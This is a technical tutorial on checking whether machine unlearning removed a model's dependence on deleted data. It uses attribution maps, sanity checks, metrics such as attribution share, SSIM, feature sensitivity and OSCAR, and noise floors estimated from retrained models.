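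For a deleted class, the raw score z is therefore the better main output to explain, with an unscaled map of the probability p beside it. If the map of z is unchanged and the map of p has faded, the operator has probably only adjusted the last layer. The auditor should also specify the class by name. Some software explains whichever class the model ranks first, so after the deletion the auditor could end up comparing a "cat" map with a "dog" map instead of comparing two "cat" maps. These problems don't arise with the harbour counter, because its output is a single total with no softmax.

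### Whether the map depends on the model

An edge detector would be useless as an attribution method because it ignores the model and would trace the same outline of a pedestrian before and after a deletion. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) found that some popular methods behaved much like this and proposed two tests to detect it.

The first test in "Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" replaces a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compares each new map with the original. A variant randomises a single layer and leaves the rest unchanged. The second test compares the maps of two networks, one trained on the correct labels and the other on shuffled labels until it has memorised more than 95% of its training set. The paper measures similarity by the rank correlation of the pixels, with and without their signs.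 For photographs, it also uses the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares local patterns of brightness, and HOG, which compares edge directions.

Plain gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed in both tests, but Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps hardly changed, no matter how many layers were random. Guided Backpropagation computes gradients but discards negative values at each ReLU during the backward pass, and Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the result by a Grad-CAM map. In a deletion check, their maps could look the same for the original, unlearned and retrained models.

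In the maps from integrated gradients and gradient times input, a bird in the test photograph remained recognisable after several blocks of layers had been randomised, and the rank correlation of absolute values with the original maps stayed high. With signs included, the correlation dropped to around zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. Both methods multiply the gradient by the image, so the bird's outline shows even if the gradient is noise. An auditor who takes absolute values before comparing maps therefore discards the signs, which are the part that changes with the model.

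Gupta and Arora (2019), in *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks*, trace part of the problem to mapping a single class. They trained a network on handwritten digits and mapped several of its class scores for an image of a 3. The 3 was also clearly visible in the maps for "5" and "7". To fix this, they keep a pixel's positive score for the chosen class only if no other class gives that pixel a higher one, and a negative score only if no other class gives it a lower one. In a random network with ten classes, this keeps about one pixel in ten, so the map is nearly blank, as it should be. The rule compares gradients, not total class scores, so it doesn't reveal a lowered bias either.

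### Disputes over the randomisation tests

A sound method can fail the first test because of the images used. If a picture has one centred object, a trained and an untrained network might both respond to that object, and the method would then give similar maps for both. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) therefore placed two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name the one from a designated group. Guided Backpropagation passed the test on these tasks. In their examples, it highlighted only the espresso for the trained network and both photographs for an untrained one. They give example maps without scores, but these are enough to show that a method can fail on ordinary photographs because of the photographs themselves.

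Passing the randomisation test can be just as misleading. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, prove that a method producing pure noise gets close to the best possible result under SSIM, because two noise maps have nothing in common. They also blurred the regions that each method scored highest and measured how far the prediction fell. Guided Backpropagation did clearly better than plain gradients on this measure, but worse in the randomisation test.

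Binder and colleagues add that randomising the top of a network should not completely change a faithful map. The lower layers still respond strongly to some regions and hardly at all to others, and the random layers mostly preserve that difference. By their formula, if the activations in one group are at least ten times as large as those in another group with the same number of activations, the group with smaller activations has at most about a 3% chance of contributing more to a randomly weighted neuron. They conclude that the randomisation test can show whether a method responds to the weights at all, but cannot rank the methods that do.

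Results from other studies fit that advice. *Evaluations and Methods for Explanation through Robustness Analysis* (2020) reports the rank correlation between maps before and after randomising the last layer: 0.30 for gradients and integrated gradients, 0.49 for removing one feature at a time, and 0.11 for SHAP. SHAP's low figure could mean that it responds most to the weights, or that its random sampling adds the most noise. Whether maps appear to change can also depend on the similarity measure. In *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026), after the last three layers of a network were randomised, maps from the SplitLRP method were almost unchanged by rank correlation (about 1.00) and HOG (about 0.99), but SSIM fell to between 0.45 and 0.56. *Playing the Network Backward* compares the distribution of paths along which a method sends credit back through the network, rather than pixels. This separated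 trained from randomised networks even where their heatmaps stayed similar.

### An entry test for deletion checks

Random weights are a much larger change than unlearning, so a method that notices them may still miss a deletion. An entry test for this purpose needs more than the original checks, and an auditor can run it on the original model before seeing the unlearned one:

1. Map the same image twice, with a new random seed or with faint noise added to the image. The two maps should be similar, which rules out methods that mostly produce noise.
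2. Replace all the model's weights with random ones. The similarity, with signs kept, should fall well below the level in step 1. This step only admits or excludes a method.
3. Map an image with two trained models that are known to use different parts of it, such as the espresso and the baboon, or a planted white square and the dog behind it. The method should highlight the right part for each model. This is the step closest to a real deletion, since both networks are trained.
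4. In one copy of the model subtract 10 from b, and in another set w to zero. The maps should respond as the algebra predicts for the chosen output.

Plain gradients pass the second step but may do poorly on the first. Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *SAM*, added faint noise to 1,735 photographs and compared the gradient maps before and after. The maps were about 36 times as similar, by rank correlation, for networks trained to withstand small image changes as for ordinary networks. The second step also suits models that locate objects instead of naming them, and *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applies the randomisation tests to several.

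### Settings to fix in advance

Most methods have settings that change the map, so the auditor should fix them in advance, just like the watched region. Bansal and colleagues found that occlusion gave a blank map when the patch was much smaller than the object. For a tennis ball 84 pixels wide, patches of 5, 17 and 29 pixels did not noticeably lower the model's confidence. For a ball 19 pixels wide, a large patch highlighted an area bigger than the ball. For a deletion check, the patch should therefore match the watched region in size, and an auditor should not compare maps made with different patches.

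LIME's map can change when only the random seed changes, but the number of pieces LIME cuts the image into matters far more. In one of Bansal and colleagues' accuracy measures, varying that number caused about 130 times as much spread as varying the seed. The auditor should use the same pieces, masks and seeds for every model, so that differences between maps come from the models, and then repeat the comparison with other seeds.

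Smoothing needs particular care because it can make different models look alike. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over many noisy copies of an image. As Bansal and colleagues raised the number of copies to 800, the maps of an ordinary network became up to 1.4 times as similar to those of a quite different network. Guided Backpropagation raised the average similarity between two such networks' maps from 0.239 to 0.377. Either method could also make an unlearned model's maps more similar to the retrained model's without any further unlearning.

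Grad-CAM's main setting is the layer, which must be the same in all three models. The main setting for integrated gradients is the baseline. In the head-and-legs model, moving the baseline from (0, 0) to (1, 0) changes both attributions from 0.5 to zero, since legs add nothing once a head is present. On images, the common black baseline gives every black pixel a score of zero, because xᵢ − x′ᵢ is zero. If the harbour's thermal camera displayed warm bodies as black, a counter could rely entirely on people and they would still score zero on the map. Sarpong and Commey recommend a blurred or average image instead. But a blurred baseline has a similar problem with smooth or blurry objects, as Choi, Duplessis and Belongie (2024) show in *Unlearning-based Neural Interpretations*.

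Choi and colleagues use unlearning to build a better baseline. For each image, their method, UNI, takes one step of gradient ascent on the model's parameters, which produces a temporary model that is less confident in the class. It then searches for a small change to the image that makes the original model respond as the temporary model does to the unchanged image. The changed image serves as the baseline for integrated gradients. If a baseline lacks the relevant features, the model's confidence should rise steadily along the path to the actual image. On a scale where 1 is a perfectly steady rise, UNI scored 0.97 on ResNet-18 and 0.95 on EfficientNet-v2, compared with 0.69 and 0.28 for standard integrated gradients.

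UNI was not designed for checking deletions and has two drawbacks when used that way. It gives each model its own baseline, so a difference between two maps mixes a change in the model with a change in the baseline. It also explains the class probability, with attributions that add up to the difference in probability between the image and the baseline. If the unlearned model already gives "cat" a probability near zero, the total is near zero however much information about cats the network retains. An auditor can avoid both problems by building the baseline once, from the original model, and reusing it to map the score z in every model. Repeating the check with a simpler baseline, such as a blurred image, shows whether the verdict depends on the first baseline.

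The last setting is normalisation. The auditor should divide all the maps by one constant taken from the original model, or record each map's raw total, so that any overall fading stays visible. The auditor should also decide how to count negative attributions. If people contribute +3 to a count and the background contributes −1, the share of people is 150% of the signed total, 75% of the absolute total and 100% of the positive part, which is the only part Grad-CAM keeps.

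## Measuring the difference between maps before and after deletion

After fixing the method and settings, an auditor has to reduce the maps to numbers. Some published metrics measure where attribution lies, and others measure only how much a map has changed. A map can change for many reasons, so a large change does not show that the model has stopped depending on the deleted data.

In the example used for all the metrics, a frame from the harbour camera is divided into 100 equal cells, and a person fills ten of them. The original model's map contains 100 units of attribution, 40 of them on the person. For simplicity, each of the person's cells holds 4 units and each of the other 90 holds two thirds of a unit.

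### Metrics for where attribution lies

The person's attribution share is 40/100 = 0.40. Pujol Vidal and colleagues average this share over N images and call the result Heatmap Coverage:

HC = (1/N) × Σⱼ [sum(Hⱼ ⊙ Mⱼ) / sum(Hⱼ)]

Hⱼ is the map for image j, and Mⱼ is a mask that is 1 inside the boxes of interest and 0 elsewhere. ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The metric is calculated once for the boxes around people and once for the boxes around the retained classes.

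The same formula has other names. Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, call it relevance mass accuracy, and *Visual Explanations from Deep Networks via Riemann-Stieltjes Integrated Gradient-based Localization* (2022) calls it pixel energy. The graph version in *Forget and Explain* is Residual Attribution:

RA = 100% × Σ_{v∈F} aᵥ / Σ_{u∈V′} aᵤ

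F is the set of deleted nodes and V′ is the set of nodes in the graph after unlearning. The attribution aᵥ is the length of the gradient of the model's error with respect to node v's features, so it is never negative.

Arras and colleagues designed their metric to grade attribution methods. They used computer-generated scenes of three to ten simple objects, with questions such as what material a particular small sphere is made of. They knew which object determined each answer, so they rated a method higher when it placed a larger share of its attribution on that object. A deletion check applies the same method to different models, so the formula compares the models instead.

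They chose the share over measures of overlap, such as the area common to the bright region and the object divided by the total area the two cover together. Overlap is highest when the bright region matches the object exactly, but a model may need only part of the object. A model that counted people by recognising only their heads would score low on overlap with the boxes around people, but its share could still be high.

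The share is sensitive to outliers. *Restricting the Flow* (2020) reports that, for a ResNet-50, this kind of score made plain gradient maps look like the best method because a few pixels with extreme values dominated the sum. In the harbour example, if a single cell of the quay gained 200 units, the person's share would fall from 0.40 to 40/300 = 0.13, even though the person's own attribution had not changed.

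Relevance rank accuracy, also from Arras and colleagues, limits the effect of outliers. If the region contains K pixels, the auditor finds the K highest-scoring pixels in the image and calculates the fraction that lie in the region. The ten highest cells in the original map are all on the person, so the score is 1.0, and the outlier on the quay would lower it only to 0.9. But the score doesn't reflect how much higher those cells are than the rest. It would stay at 1.0 if the person's cells fell from 4 units to 1.2 and the others rose to 0.98, because the person's cells would still be the highest.

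The pointing score is coarser and records only whether the brightest pixel lies in the region. It can disagree with the share of positive attribution inside the region. When *READ* (2026) compared attribution methods on 300 video clips, one method placed its maximum inside the boxes around hands and objects more often, while another placed a larger share of its positive attribution there.

All of these metrics need the mask and the map to line up. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) describes a scoring error that misaligned them. The software cropped each image to a central square before passing it to the model, but the scoring code stretched the map over the full uncropped frame. In a 4:3 frame, this moves attribution near the left and right edges by an eighth of the frame's width, which could put a distant pedestrian's attribution entirely outside the pedestrian's box.

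Colour images also require a rule for combining scores, because each pixel has a separate score for red, green and blue. If the three scores are +3, −2 and 0, adding them gives 1 and adding their absolute values gives 5. Arras and colleagues found no consensus on how to combine the channels, so they tried ten ways and reported the best one for each attribution method. In an audit, that freedom would let someone choose the rule that produces the verdict they want, so the same rule has to apply to every model.

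### When share, total and area disagree

Suppose unlearning shrinks all the attribution in the harbour map by 80%. The person now has 8 of 20 units, so the share is still 0.40. If a retrained model's map has 11 of 100 units on the person, the unlearned model relies on the person less than the retrained model does by amount, but as heavily as the original did by share. Lowering the class's bias is enough to shrink a map of class probability in this way, so the share is the safer measure here.

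The share can also fall without the person's contribution falling. If the total rises to 400 units and the person holds 48 of them, the share is 0.12, close to the retrained model's 0.11. But the person's contribution has risen from 40 units to 48, more than four times the retrained model's. *Forget and Explain* notes the reverse effect on graphs, where removing links can concentrate attribution on the target nodes. If those nodes go from 5 of 100 units to 4 of 60, their share rises from 5% to 6.7% even though their attribution falls by one unit.

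A larger region collects more attribution even from a uniform map. Dividing the region's share by the fraction of the image it covers corrects for this. In the original map, the person has 0.40/0.10 = 4 times the attribution that area alone would give. At a share of 0.12 the ratio is 1.2, and at 0.11 it is 1.1. None of the published versions of the share includes this correction.

For one image and one mask, the share and the area-adjusted share always move together. Averages over several images can move in opposite directions:

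| | Area of person | Share before | Share after | Ratio before | Ratio after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearby person | 10% | 0.40 | 0.12 | 4 | 1.2 |
| Distant person | 1% | 0.02 | 0.06 | 2 | 6 |
| Average | | 0.21 | 0.09 | 3 | 3.6 |

The average share falls by more than half, while the average ratio rises by a fifth. The nearby person dominates the average share, so that average doesn't show that the model has become more dependent on distant people. Reporting small and large regions separately avoids this problem.

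### Metrics for how much a map has changed

Pujol Vidal and colleagues also define Attention Shift, the standard deviation of the difference between two maps, averaged over images:

AS = (1/N) × Σⱼ std(Hⱼ,unlearned − Hⱼ,original)

*Forget and Explain* has two similar metrics. Heatmap Shift is the mean absolute change over all n nodes, and Explainability Score Deviation is the mean absolute change over the deleted nodes alone:

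HS = (1/n) × Σ_{v∈V} |aᵥ,before − aᵥ,after|

ESD = (1/|F|) × Σ_{v∈F} |aᵥ,before − aᵥ,after|

We can calculate all three for the harbour map by treating cells as nodes and the person's cells as F. The table gives the results for five possible maps after the deletion. The last column is the rank correlation with the original map, which is 1 when the cells have the same order in both maps.

| Map after the deletion | Total | On the person | Share | AS | HS | ESD | Rank correlation |
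|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | 100 | 11 | 0.11 | 0.97 | 0.58 | 2.9 | 1 |
| Successful unlearning | 100 | 12 | 0.12 | 0.93 | 0.56 | 2.8 | 1 |
| Everything fades by 80% | 20 | 8 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 3.2 | 1 |
| Dependence on the person grows | 100 | 68 | 0.68 | 0.93 | 0.56 | 2.8 | 1 |
| Only the background changes | 100 | 40 | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.57 |

Each of AS, HS and ESD has the same value for successful unlearning as for a growing dependence on the person, because the formulas discard the direction of the change. The person loses 28 units in the first case and gains 28 in the second. HS is highest for the faded map. It is also higher for the scrambled background, where half the background cells drop to zero and the other half double, than for successful unlearning.

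Pujol Vidal and colleagues treat a higher Attention Shift as better. Because their retrained model shifted furthest from the original, they infer that the unlearned models still attend somewhat to people. Attention Shift can't support a conclusion about people in particular because its formula contains no mask, but their Heatmap Coverage metric can.

AS also does not detect any change that is the same in every cell, because it is based on a standard deviation. If every cell gains one unit, AS is zero, even though the person now has 50 of 200 units and their share has dropped from 0.40 to 0.25.

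ESD measures the change in attribution at the deleted nodes, so it correctly gives zero when only the background changes. But if the unlearning method removes those nodes from the graph, their attribution afterward is zero by construction, and ESD is just their average attribution before deletion. HS and ESD also grow with the overall size of the gradients, which is why *Forget and Explain* compares their values only within a dataset.

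*Forget and Explain* adds two metrics that don't use attributions. Graph Edit Distance compares the local graphs from before and after deletion and counts the links found in only one of them, so it measures the change to the input graph, not to the model's weights. Graph Rule Shift fits a small decision tree to imitate the model and measures how much the number of rules drops after deletion. That number could stay the same even if every rule changed, and the paper treats Graph Rule Shift only as a diagnostic.

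Unlearning can also change maps of images that nobody asked to delete. In *Similarity-Aware Machine Unlearning*, the original network recognised a car in a test photograph with a confidence of 0.998, although its Grad-CAM map was weak. After unlearning, the map followed the car's outline much more closely and resembled the retrained model's. The photograph was never in the training set, so the change can't be a sign that the network forgot it. The paper suggests that further training on the retained images caused the change.

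### Rank correlation and structural similarity

Spearman's rank correlation compares only the order of the scores. If dᵢ is the difference between pixel i's rank in one map and its rank in the other, and there are n pixels without ties, then

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σᵢ dᵢ² / [n(n² − 1)]

A rank correlation of −1 means the reverse order, and unrelated maps score about 0. In the harbour example, where tied cells get their average rank, the correlation misses the change that matters. The person's share of the attribution falls from 0.40 in the original model to 0.12 after successful unlearning, but the correlation stays at 1 because the person's cells still have the highest scores. The correlation drops to 0.57 in the one case where the person's attribution is unchanged, because 90 of the 100 cells are background and their scores change.

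The auditor should again keep the signs of the attribution scores when correlating the two maps. If the scores are (3, −2, 1) before deletion and (−3, 2, −1) after, the correlation is −1 with signs and 1 with absolute values.

The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares maps x and y in small windows and averages the results. In each window,

SSIM = [(2μₓμᵧ + C₁)(2σₓᵧ + C₂)] / [(μₓ² + μᵧ² + C₁)(σₓ² + σᵧ² + C₂)]

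The means μ measure brightness, the variances σ² measure contrast, and the covariance σₓᵧ measures whether the two patterns match. C₁ and C₂ are small constants that prevent division by zero. SSIM is high when the same local pattern appears in the same place at similar strength.

Unlike rank correlation, SSIM can detect fading. If y = 0.2x, each of the two factors in SSIM is 2 × 0.2/(1 + 0.2²) = 0.38 when the constants are negligible, so SSIM is about 0.15. If the auditor first rescales each map to its own maximum, x and y become identical and SSIM rises to 1, which hides the fading.

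Adebayo and colleagues calibrated these measures by comparing gradient maps of 50 photographs with random noise. Rank correlation, with and without signs, and SSIM all averaged within 0.001 of zero. A value near zero therefore means that two maps are no more alike than a map and noise. A damaged model or a noisy attribution method could also produce such a value, so it doesn't show that the deletion worked.

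### Distance from the retrained model

An auditor wants the unlearned model's maps to be close to the retrained model's, and a large distance from the original model's maps does not guarantee this. Evaluations based on accuracy already use the retrained model as the reference. *Learning with Unlearning* (2026) reports the absolute difference from the retrained model's accuracy on the forget set. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) uses the Average Gap, the mean of four such differences.

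The same calculation works for attribution shares. In the harbour example, the unlearned model's share of 0.12 is 0.01 above the retrained model's. The auditor can also express the result as the fraction of the original gap that unlearning closed:

(share_original − share_unlearned) / (share_original − share_retrained) = (0.40 − 0.12) / (0.40 − 0.11) = 0.28/0.29 ≈ 97%

The result is 0% for the map that faded by 80% and −97% for the map where dependence on the person grew. A share of 0.05 would give 121%, which would mean unlearning went too far.

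The percentage becomes meaningless when the original and retrained shares are close. If those shares are 0.12 and 0.11, an unlearned model with a share of 0.13 would score −100% because of a difference of 0.01, which could easily be smaller than the variation between training runs. It is better to report all three shares alongside the percentage.

Rank correlation and SSIM are more useful when the auditor calculates them against both the original model and the retrained one. *Are We Truly Forgetting?* (2025) compares networks' internal representations in this way and finds that several unlearned models closely match a retrained model in their outputs, but their internal representations are still more similar to the original model's.

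### Feature sensitivity in Ferrari

A region's influence can also be measured without a map, by disturbing the region and recording how much the output moves. Gu, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *Ferrari*, define the sensitivity of a model f to a feature F on an input x as

s = E[‖f(x) − f(x + δ_F)‖ / ‖δ_F‖]

where δ_F is random noise added only to the feature, ‖·‖ is the length of a vector and E is the average over many draws of the noise. For the linear model 3x₁ + x₂ from the start, the sensitivity to x₁ is 3 whatever the noise. If unlearning lowers the weight to 0.5, the sensitivity falls to 0.5.

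Like the plain gradient, sensitivity can be zero where the output has levelled off, as in the head-and-legs model. It is also zero for a model that gives the same output for every image.

Ferrari is an unlearning method for federated learning that uses this definition as its training objective. The participant who wants a feature removed adjusts the shared model to minimise the average sensitivity over their own data, using 20 draws of noise per input. The other participants don't need to take part. Without the division by ‖δ_F‖, this training produced a model that assigned every input to a single class.

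Gu and colleagues simulated ten participants and three types of request:

- Sensitive features, namely the mouth in photographs of faces, marital status in census records, the number of pregnancies in diabetes records and names in film reviews.
- Backdoors, in which one participant had planted a pattern of pixels that triggered a chosen label.
- Biased features, such as the colour of handwritten digits or the mouth in a gender classifier, which the model used in place of the intended evidence.

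For the sensitive features, they measured sensitivity and ran a model inversion attack to try to reconstruct the removed feature from the model. The last column below shows the gap formula applied to their results.

| Feature and measure | Original | Retrained | Further training | Ferrari | Gap closed by Ferrari |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouth, sensitivity | 0.96 | 0.07 | 0.79 | 0.09 | 98% |
| Mouth, attack success | 84.4% | 47.5% | 77.4% | 51.3% | 90% |
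| Names, sensitivity | 0.85 | 0.07 | 0.74 | 0.08 | 99% |
| Names, attack success | 90.3% | 40.3% | 86.7% | 43.8% | 93% |

The sensitivity figures are weak evidence of forgetting because Ferrari minimises that same quantity during training. A model trained to ignore random noise on the mouth might still react when a smile replaces a closed mouth. *Mirror Mirror on the Wall, Have I Forgotten it All?* (2025) notes that some other unlearning methods are also designed to minimise the scores used to evaluate them. The inversion attack is better evidence because Ferrari does not train against it, and Ferrari closed somewhat less of the gap on that test.

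Gu and colleagues used Grad-CAM maps only for the backdoors and biased features. Before unlearning, the map for a backdoored model was brightest on a 5 × 5 square in the top-left corner. After unlearning with Ferrari, the bright region moved to the digit or the car in the picture, as it did after retraining. In the biased gender classifier, the bright region spread from the mouth to the rest of the face. They judged these maps by eye and reported sensitivity only for the sensitive features, so the experiments don't show whether low sensitivity goes with a low attribution share.

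They had a practical reason for wanting a metric that needs no retrained model, since retraining without mouths requires altering every training photograph. Filling the mouth region with random noise cut accuracy from 95.86% to 75.51%, and blacking it out cut it to 68.37%. Some of that loss may come from losing the information in the mouth, but a black rectangle is also a new pattern that no ordinary photograph contains. When an auditor then maps an unaltered photograph, it contains a real mouth, which the retrained model never encountered in training, so the model's attribution in that region is a doubtful reference. Pasting in mouths from randomly chosen other faces would keep the region realistic while breaking its link with the label, although the model might learn to detect the seams.

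Ferrari's results depend on comparison with this doubtful reference, the retrained model. In the main experiment on mouths, test accuracy was 94.87% for the original model, 79.46% for the retrained model and 92.26% for Ferrari. Gu and colleagues present Ferrari's higher accuracy as an advantage over retraining. But if the retrained model is the standard for successful deletion, Ferrari has not matched it, because their accuracies differ by about 13 points. If the altered photographs made the retrained model a poor standard, matching its sensitivity of 0.07 is not strong evidence of deletion.

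### Comparing the order of regions with OSCAR

The metrics so far require the auditor to know which region to watch. OSCAR, which Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, developed to detect shortcuts, looks for a pattern across the whole image instead. It works in four steps:

1. Divide every image into the same regions, for example with a 16 × 16 grid, and average the attribution within each region.
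2. In each image, rank the regions from most to least important.
3. For each model, take the median rank of every region over all the test images. This list is the model's rank profile.
4. Calculate the correlations between the profiles of three models.

The three models are the one under test, a reference model trained on balanced data, and a model trained to predict the suspected shortcut. In one experiment, the model under test learned to classify hair colour from 4,975 blond women and 4,975 men with other hair colours, but only 25 blond men and 25 women who were not blond. It could therefore use gender as a shortcut, so the third model predicted gender.

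The main result is a partial correlation. It measures how far the tested model A and the shortcut model B agree beyond what their similarity to the reference model C explains. In terms of the ordinary correlations r between the profiles, it is

r_AB·C = (r_AB − r_AC × r_BC) / √[(1 − r_AC²)(1 − r_BC²)]

With a ResNet-50 and a 16 × 16 grid, Achara and colleagues found a partial correlation of 0.96 for hair colour and gender in face images. It was 0.91 for a chest X-ray classifier that could use the patient's sex. As they added counterexamples, up to 40% of the training data, the partial correlation fell below zero for the faces and towards zero for the X-rays. The ordinary correlation between A and B changed less.

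A test of the network's internal activations could not make this distinction. A simple classifier recovered gender from the activations of the biased and balanced hair-colour models about equally well, scoring 0.982 and 0.972, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Both models contained information about gender, but the biased one relied on it more.

Achara and colleagues also checked whether the regions behind the correlation affected the predictions. In the biased hair-colour network, they reduced the weight of those regions and raised the weight of regions linked to the task. The network's accuracy on its worst-performing group rose from 20.8% to 74.8%. When they moved the weights to random places instead, it averaged 21.1%. The same procedure made little difference on the X-rays, so the link between the regions and the predictions is less certain there.

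For a deletion check, the unlearned model could take the place of A and the retrained model the place of C. For the harbour, B could be a separate network trained to count only people. Suppose the correlations are 0.6 between the unlearned model and the people counter, 0.7 between the unlearned and retrained models, and 0.5 between the people counter and the retrained model. The partial correlation is then

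(0.6 − 0.7 × 0.5) / √[(1 − 0.49)(1 − 0.25)] ≈ 0.40

A positive value like this would suggest that the unlearned model differs from the retrained one in the direction of counting people. The original model would be a worse choice for B because the unlearned model starts from the original's weights, so the two can share random effects of one training run that have nothing to do with people.

OSCAR needs images in which the same position always shows roughly the same thing, as in cropped faces or X-rays. The harbour camera may be fixed, but people walk around, so an auditor would learn little about them from the median rank of a grid cell. The auditor could instead rank types of region, such as people, bicycles, vehicles, quay and water, though five ranks would give only a rough correlation.

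Ranks also discard the size of the values. In the harbour example, the person's cells come first before and after successful unlearning, so the rank profile would not change even though the share fell from 0.40 to 0.12. A tiny difference from the retrained model can also produce a high partial correlation if it follows the right pattern. OSCAR is therefore better at finding a suspicious region than at measuring how much dependence remains there.

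### Choosing a metric

| What the auditor wants to know | Metric | What to report with it |
|---|---|---|
| How much of the map lies on a known region | Attribution share (HC or RA) | The raw total, and the ratio to area if region sizes vary |
| Whether a few extreme pixels distort the share | Relevance rank accuracy | The share |
| How close unlearning came to retraining | Difference from the retrained share | All three shares and the fraction of the gap closed |
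| Whether two maps have a similar pattern | Signed rank correlation or SSIM | The same measure against both the original and retrained models |
| Whether a map changed at all | AS, HS or ESD | The share, to show where the change went |
| Whether the output responds to a region | Feature sensitivity | A test that the unlearning method did not optimise |
| Which region to suspect, when images line up | OSCAR | The share in the region it finds |

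## Setting the threshold with retrained models and control data

In the harbour example, the unlearned model put 12% of its attribution on the person and the retrained model put 11%. The auditor can't interpret this difference without knowing how much the share varies among models trained without the deleted data. If retraining with other random seeds gives anything from 9% to 13%, a share of 12% is ordinary. If retrained models always land between 10.9% and 11.1%, a share of 12% is a sign of residual dependence. This variation among retrained models is the noise floor, and the threshold has to allow for it.

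An auditor can make four comparisons, and only the third measures the noise floor:

| Comparison | What it measures | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Original and unlearned models | How much unlearning changed the map | Whether the map moved towards the retrained model's |
| Unlearned and retrained models | The distance from the reference | Whether two retrained models would differ as much |
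| Retrained models with different seeds | The noise floor | Where the unlearned model lies |
| Forget set and matched retained data | Whether the change is specific to the deleted data | Whether the change went far enough |

### How much attributions vary between training runs

A seed is a number that fixes the random choices in training, such as the starting weights and the order of the data. In *On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed*, Madhyastha and Jain (2019) trained text classifiers ten times with identical settings and different seeds. On average, 40% to 60% of the words or other units that were most important for one model were not among the most important for another. Attention weights, gradients and LIME all showed this instability, although the accuracy of a typical classifier varied by only about 1.5 percentage points.

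Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) separated the sources of this variation in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*. They trained pools of 100 networks that differed only in their starting weights, only in the order of the data, or only in dropout, which switches off random units during training. They measured how many top-scoring features two networks shared when both gave the same answer. Different starting weights generally led to the least overlap on tabular data, while the three sources differed less on images. An auditor who starts every retrained model from the same weights may therefore underestimate the noise floor, especially for tabular data.

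The most extreme result comes from *What makes vertical federated learning work with thirteen samples?* (Victor, 2026), which trained networks to detect heat stress in corals from 13 samples, each with 90,579 measurements of gene activity, proteins, metabolites and microbes. Each network kept the features with the largest gradients. On a stability index where 0 means random selection and 1 means identical selections, these subsets scored 0.00 to 0.06 across seeds. With the same seed and different training samples, they scored 0.13 to 0.30.

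If an auditor deleted one of those 13 samples and retrained with a new seed, almost the whole list of important features would change, and hardly any of the change would be due to the deletion. But Victor scored the features after only 20 small training steps, when the networks' gradients still mostly reflected the random starting weights, so the figures don't describe a fully trained network.

Other measures are much steadier. Achara and colleagues retrained their models with several seeds and found that OSCAR's correlations between region rankings stayed stable for two image networks, ResNet-50 and InceptionV3. OSCAR uses medians over the whole test set, which even out the peculiarities of individual maps. *Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (2026) compared four seeds of networks that plan delivery routes. The most important stop was the same for two seeds only about half the time. The most important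 family of features was the same 95% to 99% of the time for one type of network, but only about 63% of the time for some others.

Coarse measures are thus often steadier than fine rankings. An attribution share is coarse too, because it adds up a whole region and averages over many images. More images can't remove all the variation, though. If σ_seed is the standard deviation between training runs and σ_image the standard deviation between images, the variance of an average share over N images is

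σ_seed² + σ_image²/N

With σ_seed = 0.016 and σ_image = 0.10, the standard deviation is 0.019 for 100 images and 0.016 for 10,000. Nearly all of the remaining variation comes from the training seed, so the auditor needs more retrained models to estimate it.

Repeating the unlearning doesn't help either. Lanyon, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning*, trained image classifiers with 75 seeds and ran each unlearning method ten times on each classifier. With I original models and J unlearning runs on each, the variance of the average result is

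(1/I) × (σ_train² + σ_unlearn²/J)

With the unlearning method UNSIR, accuracy on the forget set varied more between original models (a variance of about 38.6 squared percentage points) than between unlearning runs (22.9). The average of ten runs on one original model therefore has a standard deviation of 6.4 points, compared with 2.5 for the average of one run on each of ten original models. An auditor who checks one deployed model doesn't need to average over other originals, but they can't rely on a published score for the same unlearning method, because that score may come from a single original model on which the method happened to work well.

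The retrained models should be trained the same way as the original, except for the deleted data and the seed. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) finds that accurate models of different types disagree about which features matter, so a decision tree is a poor reference for a neural network. The order of training can also matter. In *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025), the results of unlearning in language models depended on the model's training path, and small differences between seeds grew as unlearning continued.

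### Scoring retrained models against one another

Several papers from 2026 measure the best attainable value by running the same test on retrained models as on unlearned ones. In *Erased, but Not Gone*, Yong, Ong and Chan (2026) retrained ten networks without one class of CIFAR-10 and compared their representations of the deleted images using centered kernel alignment (CKA), a similarity score with a maximum of 1. Pairs of retrained networks gave a reference interval of 0.777 to 0.836, so a score near 0.8 is as good as retraining, and 1 is not a realistic goal.

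The original network's average similarity to the retrained networks was 0.580. Unlearning with a method called SCRUB lowered it to 0.517, even though accuracy on the deleted class fell to zero. Unlearning had moved the network further from the retrained ones, but this would have looked like progress to anyone who compared only the original and unlearned networks.

Ten networks form 45 pairs, but the 45 scores are not independent because each network appears in nine of them. Yong and colleagues therefore resampled whole networks 10,000 times and rebuilt the interval each time. They recorded a detected difference if the tested network fell outside the interval in at least 95% of the draws, "no signature" if it did so in 5% or less, and an inconclusive result for anything in between. As a control, they tested another retrained network, not among the ten. It showed no signature on five of the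 six measures and was inconclusive on the sixth, where it fell outside the interval in 18% of the draws.

They treat a result outside the interval as evidence that the model differs from a retrained one, but they don't treat a result inside it as proof of complete forgetting. They measure representations rather than attributions, but an auditor could apply the same procedure to attribution shares.

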